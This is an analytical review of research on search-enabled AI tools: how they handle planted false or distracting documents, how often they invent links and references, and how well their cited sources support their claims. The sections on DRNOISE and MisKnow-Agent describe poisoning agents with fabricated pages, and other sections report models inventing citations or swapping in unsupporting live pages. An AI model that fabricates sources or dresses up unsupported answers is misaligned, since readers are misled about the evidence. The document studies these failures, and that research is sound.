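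When every document was irrelevant, the systems failed in different ways. Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, answered 79.2% of questions wrongly, compared with 19.5% when all the documents were good. The small versions of GPT-5 mostly abstained or kept searching until they reached the limit of 100 searches. The loss of abstention in the 2024 models is therefore not inevitable, and training probably explains much of it.

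A model can miss the answer on a helpful page when the search also returns many related pages. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions designed to produce poor search results. In one version, the model received one helpful page along with 12, 20 or 30 pages that looked relevant but were not. With the helpful page at the top, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 extra pages to 3.9% with 30. GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model, fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. Retrieving more pages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but some models then fail to find it.

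### Conflict between memory and documents

A model may also retrieve a page that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, it may have learned that the Aldermere bridge opened in 1934, but the top result gives 1931. Its training makes "1934" a likely answer, while the page makes "1931" likely. The basic design of RAG doesn't determine which is more reliable. If the model follows the page, a wrong page can do more harm when the model already knows the answer, because it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

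SealQA's main experiment fits this account. Pham and colleagues wrote a set of 254 questions, Seal-Hard, for which search results either mix correct and misleading answers or contain no correct answer. They tested some models with ChatGPT's built-in search and others by pasting Google results into the prompt.

| Accuracy on Seal-Hard | How the model got search results | Without search | With search |
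|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT search | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | ChatGPT search | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Pasted into the prompt | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | ChatGPT search | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Pasted into the prompt | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pasted into the prompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |

Search halved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. The fall is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to put down to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, however, DeepSeek-R1 scores 19.3% without search and 15.4% with it, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The two small drops in the table mean little, since they amount to one question for GPT-4.1 and five for GPT-4.1 mini.

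Accuracy fell mainly on questions that DeepSeek-R1 could often answer from memory. It dropped from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about events before 2024, but rose from zero to 5.4%, or about three correct answers, on questions about 2025. Some of the drop may reflect abstentions rather than wrong answers, since DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer more often than OpenAI's models did.

SealQA tests search on questions that its creators revised until several models repeatedly failed them. For the hardest 111 questions, known as Seal-0, those failures included attempts with browsing. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions. Search still raised GPT-5's accuracy by 26 points, but GPT-5 was tested after the questions were public, so it may have found the answers online.

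Newer models score higher on Seal-0 than GPT-5, which got 43.2% with search. Wizwand's *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 50%, and LLM Stats lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 57.4%. These scores don't measure how much search contributed.

Memory can also protect a model from bad documents. When Rousseau and colleagues made every document false, GPT-5 mini still correctly answered 60% of the questions from HotpotQA, an older test based on Wikipedia. All the systems had close to zero accuracy on newer questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which models cannot answer from memory. If GPT-5 mini had cited one of the false pages for a correct answer, that answer would have been a true claim with a support failure.

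### Faithful repetition of a false page

When a tool accurately repeats a false page, such as the blog with the wrong date for the Aldermere bridge, it makes a factual error even though the source supports its claim. Anyone who checks only for that support will mark the claim as correct.

Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University and two other universities wrote 100 tasks about invented businesses for *DRNOISE* (2026), such as finding which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. No single document stated the answer, but a model could work it out by combining several records. In a second run, the researchers kept all the true records and added one ordinary-looking page that stated a wrong answer.

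With the false page present, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% to 26.0%. In most of the new errors, the models gave the planted answer. GPT-5.4 switched to that answer on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the false page.

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of the true records in every task. But with the false page present, it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it gathered a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. It could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence, but it often stopped searching too early. Stopping early does not explain every failure, because in some runs the model had already retrieved records that refuted the false answer.

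In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on deep research agents. They used a program called MisKnow-Agent to choose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generate documents supporting it. After filtering, they had 5,933 documents in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts. They added these to the material available to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. They counted a failure only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion rather than merely mentioning it. The model used to judge the reports agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

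None of the reports reached the chosen conclusion with no false documents, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. The 0% starting point shows only that the original reports did not contain this particular error, and they may have contained others.

A document's style mattered more than its rank in the search results. Documents written like academic papers led to the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Moving the documents from the top of the results to the bottom changed the rate by less than two percentage points. Timing had the largest effect. The rate was 40.5% when the documents were present from the start and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, perhaps because the agent did no further research that might have contradicted them.

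Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all classified as misleading, so the agents' errors were not simply a failure to recognise false documents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, one of the five, had also written the documents, yet 60% to 65% of its reports adopted the false conclusions when it powered the research agents. Checking a document when asked to is evidently easier than deciding to check it in the middle of a long task. Telling DeerFlow to verify its evidence reduced the failure rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

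### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments measured how often real searches return bad pages, so the rate at which agents adopt a false page can't by itself show how often reports contain false conclusions. If, hypothetically, one report in fifty involved a persuasive false page, an adoption rate of 54.7% would mean that about 1.1% of reports contained the false conclusion. The true frequency of such pages could be much higher for obscure or commercially valuable subjects. A false page must also be indexed and rank high enough for a consumer tool to retrieve it. Researchers can test this by planting invented pages on the live web.

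The fixed collections also omit much of what a product does. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture how the live web changes. DeepStress returns one document per search, so the systems it tests never receive several sources together. Rousseau and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to systems that rerank results or use subagents, as many commercial tools do. Documents written by a language model may also be neater and more direct than real pages.

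DRNOISE is an especially hard test because a page states the false answer outright, but no page states the correct one. On the web, the correct answer to a common question usually appears in plain words somewhere. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a page that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks despite the false page, up from 12 in the comparison run.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Gemini Deep Research is the test closest to a consumer product. With its own web search running, Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. When the three documents came from obscure-sounding institutions, the rate was only 8%. But Zhu and colleagues could not put documents into Google's search results, so they supplied them through the feature for a user's own sources. An agent might reasonably give those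 more weight than a page it found on the web.

Evidence from ordinary searches is less alarming. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI asked six models with web search about the daily news. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of their study, the models were generally accurate, and their wrong answers were usually caused by retrieving unhelpful articles.

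## Audits of whether the cited sources exist

Tools with web search still cite pages that don't exist, although much less often than models that write references from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the largest count of links. In answers from ten systems with web access, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links were dead and had no record in a web archive, which suggests that the pages never existed.

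These citations to nonexistent sources are odd, because a search tool gives the model real addresses to copy. Rao and colleagues point out that some early research systems could cite only pages they had fetched, so they could not invent an address. Commercial tools may let the model write the link itself, and it can then produce one from memory or garble one it retrieved. Models still do much worse without search. In a medical study that Rao and colleagues summarise, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that only 40% to 70% of links were valid when models had no web access. Search also removed most of the bad references in HALLUHARD.

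### How to test a link

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and other researchers had already collected answers from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of these systems, all from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They report 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably includes links from systems they did not analyse. The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. They put these to three models, two of them newer than any of the ten, and collected 168,021 links.

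In the first of the test's two steps, a program requests each address. A link counts as dead if the site returns an error other than 403, fails to connect or takes too long to respond. Many sites send error 403 to refuse automated visitors.

The program then looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. If there is no copy, Rao and colleagues classify the link as hallucinated. In other words,

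invented links = dead links − dead links with an archived copy

Suppose a tool cites a page on the Aldermere council's website about the suspension bridge, and the link leads to an error. If the archive saved that page in 2019, the council has probably reorganised its site. If the archive has no copy, the test counts the page as invented.

### Ten systems compared

| System | Links | Dead | Dead, archived copy | Dead, no archived copy |
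|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
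| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

The last column shows what Rao and colleagues report as the hallucination rate. The two deep research agents had a pooled rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many steps of searching and writing, and that an agent may combine parts of several real addresses into a plausible new one.

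The pooled figure mostly reflects Gemini, though, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. Google's agent had nearly three times the rate of invented links of Google's search-augmented models. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search-augmented models as a group, and than any of the four OpenAI models among them. We can't tell from two agents with such different results whether deep research agents in general invent more links. Rao and colleagues think OpenAI may have restricted its agent to citing pages it had visited, but they could not check this from outside.

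The number of invented links matters to a reader as well as the rate. Gemini's reports had 113 links on average, so at a rate of 13.3%, about 15 per report would be invented. OpenAI's reports had 41 on average, of which one or two would be invented.

The published confidence interval for Gemini's agent, 12.7% to 13.9%, appears to be calculated as if every link were independent, although the links come from at most 100 reports. If links in the same report had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to roughly 11% to 15.5%, still well above every other system in the table.

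Rao and colleagues left out three other systems because every link from them counted as invented, which the researchers took to mean that these systems had not really searched the web. The link data for the three also had gaps, so the exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the worst results. However, the ten systems in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. There appears to be no comparable count for models released in 2026.

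### Dead links in different fields

On ExpertQA, 8.2% of links were dead. Rates ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and the gap between fields was wider for individual models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a dead-link rate of 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The healthcare rate was 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates cover all dead links, including stale ones, so they don't measure how often models invent addresses. Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the output of each company's search tool, not from the text of the answers, which left the models little chance to invent them. The differences between fields therefore probably depend more on how often websites move their pages and how quickly search indexes are updated. Rao and colleagues note that medical sites change often.

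Small decisions about the test also affect these rates. Reddit, which accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links, blocks rapid automated checks. Rao and colleagues opened some of the Reddit links individually, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live. Excluding them would raise GPT-5.1's dead-link rate from 8.5% to 10.4%.

### Why the rate is not a lower bound

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, which is too strong because the Wayback Machine does not save every page. A real page counts as invented if the archive missed it and it later went offline. They acknowledge this error in a footnote but argue that other errors outweigh it.

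We can work out how much the missing pages could matter. If the archive holds a share a of the real pages that have since died, then

invented links = dead links − (dead links with an archived copy ÷ a)

Nobody knows a for these links, so the columns below simply try three values.

| Share of links invented | a = 100% | a = 80% | a = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
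| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 1.9% | about 0% |

Gaps in the archive could explain the low rates of invented links. If the archive missed about a third of the real pages that have gone offline, OpenAI's agent may have invented no links at all. The archive would have to have missed more than 70% of those pages to fully explain the result for Gemini's agent.

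The results for the four OpenAI search models are harder to interpret. Together, the models cited about 109 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models invented every one. That could be right, but such a uniform result might also come from the way the links were looked up. For example, some tools add tracking codes to the ends of their links, and the archive may have no record of that exact address even if it saved the page.

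Another overcount comes from the first step of the main test, which counts failed connections as dead links. Rao and colleagues took a sample of links that their checking tool could not classify and opened them in a real browser. Of the 65 that had originally failed to connect, about half led to a working site.

Other errors do hide invented links. Some websites respond to any unknown address by showing their home page, so an invented link looks live. The test also exempts every link that returns a 403 refusal. These made up 6.6% to 17.0% of the ExpertQA links, and most of them led to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues defend this exemption with the same browser check, in which 99.7% of the refused links were "not dead". But most of those led to a paywall or a page that blocks robots. A paywall shows that the publisher's site is running, but it may look the same whether or not the cited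 article exists.

The published rates are best taken as rough estimates, because there are errors in both directions and nobody has measured how large they are. The rates also don't measure whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, since a working link to an irrelevant page passes the test.

### Repairing dead links

Models can remove most dead links if they can check them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that reports whether a link is live, dead with an archived copy, or probably invented. The models answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could replace links that failed the check.

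| Dead links | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. A separate breakdown of the same experiment, apparently covering every link the models proposed, still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, depending on the model.

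Even with access to the checker, 7.5% of the links in the final answers from GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, were dead. The model called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

This repair can also make an answer look better than it is. A model that detects a dead link can look for another source and revise the claim to match, or it can attach any live page on the subject. The second option replaces a dead link with a page that doesn't support the claim, which a reader is less likely to notice. Rao and colleagues measured only whether the links worked.

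### News excerpts

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports an earlier test of consumer products that found far more broken links. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, which made 1,600 queries across the eight tools. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

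The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity's free version was wrong on 37%, and xAI's Grok 3 on 94%. More than half the responses from Grok 3 and Gemini cited a URL that led to an error page, including 154 of Grok 3's 200 responses.

CJR groups these links together as "fabricated or broken" without checking archives to separate the two. But the articles were easy to find on Google at the time, so when Grok 3 named the right article and gave a dead address for it, as it often did, the address is unlikely to have been an old link. Many news sites build their addresses from the date and the headline, so a model can easily make up a convincing one.

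The test was unusual in requiring a web address every time, and few people use a chatbot to identify a quotation. The tools could decline to answer, but only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly and never declined. Several publishers blocked some of the tools from reading their sites, so those tools may have been unable to find the article. The researchers ran each query only once and warn that a second run would probably give different answers.

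Nobody seems to have repeated the test since. It found that 77% of Grok 3's responses led to error pages, but that figure comes from one early 2025 product on one difficult task, so it is a poor guide to how often today's tools invent sources.

### References in published papers

Invented references also turn up in finished work. These cases show that the problem has consequences outside tests, but they are much weaker evidence about retrieval.

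Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each reference's title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. They then used a language model to discard items that were not academic works and to clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

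Some real references fail all these checks because of typing errors, foreign-language titles or gaps in the databases. Such failures existed before anyone used ChatGPT, and the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues took that earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess:

invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

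If 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now, a million references would contain about 4,000 invented ones, but the method can't identify them.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. That is about 12,700 invented references a month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample. They estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued through December.

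The baseline accounts well for constant errors but not for new ones. If authors started citing more blog posts or very recent papers after 2022, the unmatched share could rise even if no references were invented. Zhao and colleagues still have evidence that AI is involved, because the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of language models. Their estimate could also be too low. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and an invented reference can pass that check once enough authors have copied it.

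İlter's audit of 50 survey papers on language models shows what can happen without a baseline. In January 2026, he reported that 17.0% of the citations led to no source. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), he withdrew that result in November and put the rate at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. His first program had read citations from PDF files, where missing spaces and stray characters broke valid identifiers. None of the 731 supposedly phantom citations that he could trace to a paper's source files had been invented. Audits of links face the same danger, since a program that extracts one character too many creates an address that never existed.

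Nine of the 13 invented references that İlter found combined parts of real works. One gave the correct identifier for a real paper, Self-Refine, but listed made-up authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. This reference would pass a link check because its identifier leads to a real paper.

### Why published references don't identify the tool

The total in published papers depends on several things besides how often tools invent sources:

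invented references in print = references taken from AI tools × share invented × share that nobody caught

Researchers know none of the three quantities on the right. If authors checked nothing and their tools invented half the references they supplied, the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues found in arXiv would mean that only about one reference in 128 came from AI. Half is within the 14% to 95% range that *GhostCite* (2026) reports for 13 language models. If authors instead used search tools that invented 5%, the same 0.39% would mean that about one reference in 13 came from AI.

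The rising total doesn't show whether retrieval reduces the invention of sources either. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest increase began in mid-2024 and continued while retrieval systems improved, and they suggest that AI search and research assistants may be responsible. But if tools became half as likely to invent a source and authors took ten times as many references from them, the total would still rise fivefold.

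Company reports raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI and customer experience with 45 citations. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, checked them in *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found that only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 were altered versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. According to Going Concern, an accounting news site, KPMG withdrew the report and promised to investigate after the *Financial Times* covered the findings.

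Whether the 28 altered citations count as invented depends on the definition. One is titled "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT", while the matching press release from the carmaker Škoda is titled "Škoda's voice assistant Laura now enhanced with ChatGPT capabilities". GPTZero treats changes like this as possible hallucinations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, is much stricter. It counts a reference only if it contains fabricated details and repeated manual searches find no matching publication, which would exclude all 28.

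The altered titles could have come from a tool that found real pages but described them inaccurately, which is roughly what GPTZero suspects. This is still a guess, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

### Court filings

Court records are useful because a judge has usually looked into the matter. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) gave the total as about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, reported that it had reached 2,184 by October 2026.

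These decisions rarely identify the tool. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found a named tool in only 34, of which 18 involved ChatGPT. A year later, Vaquill AI counted 587 such entries, of which 117 (20%) named the tool and most of the rest listed it as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A court needs to know whether the cited cases are real and whether the lawyer checked them, and it can usually decide that without identifying the software.

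If a ruling mentions only "ChatGPT", we can't tell whether search was on. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), from the Tow Center, reports that a *Wired* journalist asked ChatGPT about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after American forces had seized him, and was told it had not happened. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

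Some cases do involve products built around legal databases. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the company behind Westlaw. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of errors from legal tools that use retrieval. The case is a counterexample to any promise that such tools are safe, but to estimate an error rate we would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with CoCounsel and how many contained mistakes that nobody noticed.

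### Invented sources that a search can find

Invented sources sometimes appear in search results. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both imported the full text of the fake case and added links to its citations. They removed the text within days. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

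A research tool can cite a work that does not exist by accurately copying a fabricated reference from a real page it retrieved. A link check would miss this error if the tool linked to the page where it found the reference. The error also would not be evidence that the model had ignored its search results, since it would have come from them.

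## Audits of whether the cited sources support the claims

Auditors find real pages that don't support the claims they are cited for far more often than they find invented sources. Two audits of Google AI Overviews in early 2026 put the share of unsupported claims at 11% and 33%, and audits of other tools have produced figures above 50%. Much of the variation comes from differences in how the auditors counted.

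### How auditors measure support

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang established the method in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They had people read answers from four early AI search tools, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Later researchers kept these two measures but did most of the reading with judge models, which can check tens of thousands of claims.

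In most of these audits, much as in HALLUHARD, a judge model compares atomic claims with the cited pages, and people repeat a sample of its decisions. The result depends on how the auditor splits the answer. Suppose a tool writes that Aldermere's suspension bridge was designed by a local engineer, opened in 1934 and cost £40,000, but the cited page gives only the designer and the date. One of the three atomic claims fails, but an auditor who judged whole sentences would count the entire sentence as a failure.

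Audits can introduce errors at every step, and Xu and colleagues, who ran the larger of the two AI Overviews audits, measured theirs more carefully than most. Two annotators checked 1,379 claims that the model had extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 were faulty, but the model had missed another 273 facts, about one in six of those in the overviews. The annotators also checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98, finding the other two too lenient.

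### Two audits of Google AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. About half the searches concerned sports. The study used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to judge the claims in each overview. The model received the text of every cited page except social media pages and gave each claim one of five labels.

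| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | That finishing time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2024 on one page and 2023 on another |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon without entering orbit |
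| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale through AXS | No mention of AXS |

The 11.0% of claims counted as unsupported are those in the last three rows, so the 4.1% that conflict with the cited pages include 1.4% where the pages conflict with each other. An overview that gives one of two published dates at least has a source for that date, though it should probably tell the reader that the sources disagree.

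The 11.0% may be too high because Xu and colleagues could not read everything Google cited. They didn't download pages from YouTube, Facebook and seven other social platforms, and more than half of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one social media page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Live information was also hard to check. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a weather feed, and the numbers on the cited weather page had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded it. This was the main reason that fewer than half the claims in the climate category counted as supported.

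The judge also wrongly accepted some claims, which makes the measured unsupported share too low. In the human check, one of the 20 "clear" verdicts and one of the 20 "vague" verdicts were wrong. If 5% of all the claims the judge accepted were unsupported, the unsupported share would rise to about 15%, but two errors are too few to base a correction on.

Once Xu and colleagues set aside searches for live information, support for the claims varied little by subject. It ranged from 85.9% to 94.8% in 18 of the 19 categories and was highest for health. Support was also almost unrelated to the cited source's credibility score (the correlation was about 0.05), so citing more reputable pages would probably do little to reduce unsupported claims.

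Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran the other audit for *The New York Times*. It used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote Google's AI Overviews, and in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's judge model, HallOumi++, decided whether the sources supported the text. The overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

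Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims in Gemini 3's overviews, and that only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

### Reconciling 11% with 33%

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, Gemini 3 round |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA |
| Overviews assessed | 7,491 | 1,609 |
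| Claims per overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Text given to the judge | Full text of cited pages, except social media | Only the passages that the citations pointed to |
| Unsupported claims | 11.0% | 33% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 41.9% | 39% to 48% |

The last cell is a range because 9% of the overviews gave a wrong answer. Webb's 39% leaves these out, but some of them may have been fully supported by a page that was itself wrong.

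The two audits differ by a factor of three on claims but hardly at all on whole overviews. Oumi counted 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews, or about three each. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, the share of overviews with full support would be

0.67³ ≈ 30%

For Xu and colleagues, with 13 claims per overview, the same calculation gives

0.89¹³ ≈ 22%

Both published shares are higher, so failures cluster. Even so, the number of claims per overview explains how the two audits' results can be so similar for whole overviews and so different for individual claims.

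Part of the remaining difference between 11% and 33% per claim may come from the size of a claim. Xu and colleagues split compound sentences into single facts, whereas Webb describes a judge that checks each sentence. If a sentence contains three facts and each has an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the sentence has about a 30% chance of failing (1 − 0.89³). That is close to Oumi's figure, even if the overviews were equally good. Because failures cluster, the real effect is probably smaller.

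Oumi also gave its judge much less text. Many citations in AI Overviews link to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi used only overviews in which every citation did so and the passage could be found. Webb concedes that Google's model may have used other parts of the page, or sources it didn't list. If the highlighted passage about the Aldermere bridge gives the date and the next paragraph gives the cost, Oumi's judge would reject a claim about the cost that the judge used by Xu and colleagues would accept. Oumi's stricter test is relevant to people who read only the highlighted words, but the full-text test is better for those willing to read the page.

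The questions also differed. Dozens of news sites may report the facts behind a trending search, while the answer to a SimpleQA question may be on only a few pages. The judges were different models with different rules. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim even when the source supported it only in broader terms. HallOumi++ has separate labels for inferred, embellished and common-knowledge claims, so the rate depends on which of these are counted as supported. Oumi checked the judge by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found very few mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

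For now, 11% is the better estimate of how often a claim in an AI Overview has no support in any of its cited pages, because it comes from real searches, fuller text and a better-documented check of the judge. No one seems to have run both methods on the same overviews, which would show how much each difference matters.

### More accurate answers with less support

The most widely reported finding from Oumi's audit was that the cited sources supported the overviews less well as the overviews' accuracy improved. This finding is based on the 158 questions for which Oumi could assess the overviews in both rounds.

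| Same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The Decoder describes the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, but Oumi's chart gives them as shares of all answers. Among correct answers, the shares would be about 42% and 60%.

The rise from 37% to 56% is about 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance even with only 158 questions. Accuracy on the same questions rose five points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors. The evidence that support fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that accuracy rose, at least on this matched set.

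Longer answers could explain the fall in support. Suppose each claim still had a 76% chance of being supported, but the average correct overview grew from two claims to about three and a half with Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews with every claim supported would drop from 58% to about 40%, as it did in Oumi's data. Webb instead suggests that newer reasoning models may hallucinate more, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

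An overview in the middle row of the table may contain no errors. Oumi checked whether the cited sources supported each claim, but it checked only the answer to the question for accuracy.

Some overviews failed on both counts. *The New York Times* found one that cited a website listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, yet said there was no record of his induction. Another named the wrong river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, after misreading a tourism site. A third gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, and its three sources disagreed about the year. In the first two cases, retrieval had found useful pages, and the model introduced the error when it wrote the answer.

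### Google's objections and the 28% figure

Google said the audit had "serious holes". It objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, that SimpleQA contains errors, and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who called the last objection "somewhat valid". Sap also defended testing through the ordinary search page, since Google offers researchers no controlled way to query the product.

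Errors in SimpleQA could account for some of the 9% of answers that Oumi marked wrong, because about 3% of the questions may be faulty. These errors can't explain the unsupported claims, because the judge checked those against the cited pages, not SimpleQA's answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, differ by no more than about three percentage points. This reasonably answers the complaint about faulty questions, but the corrected version is no closer to what people ordinarily search for.

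Oumi has a commercial interest in the result. Webb's article advertises the company's platform and presents the audit as a demonstration of its judge model. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Google has its own interest in disputing them. More importantly, Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so nobody outside the company could rerun that part of the audit.

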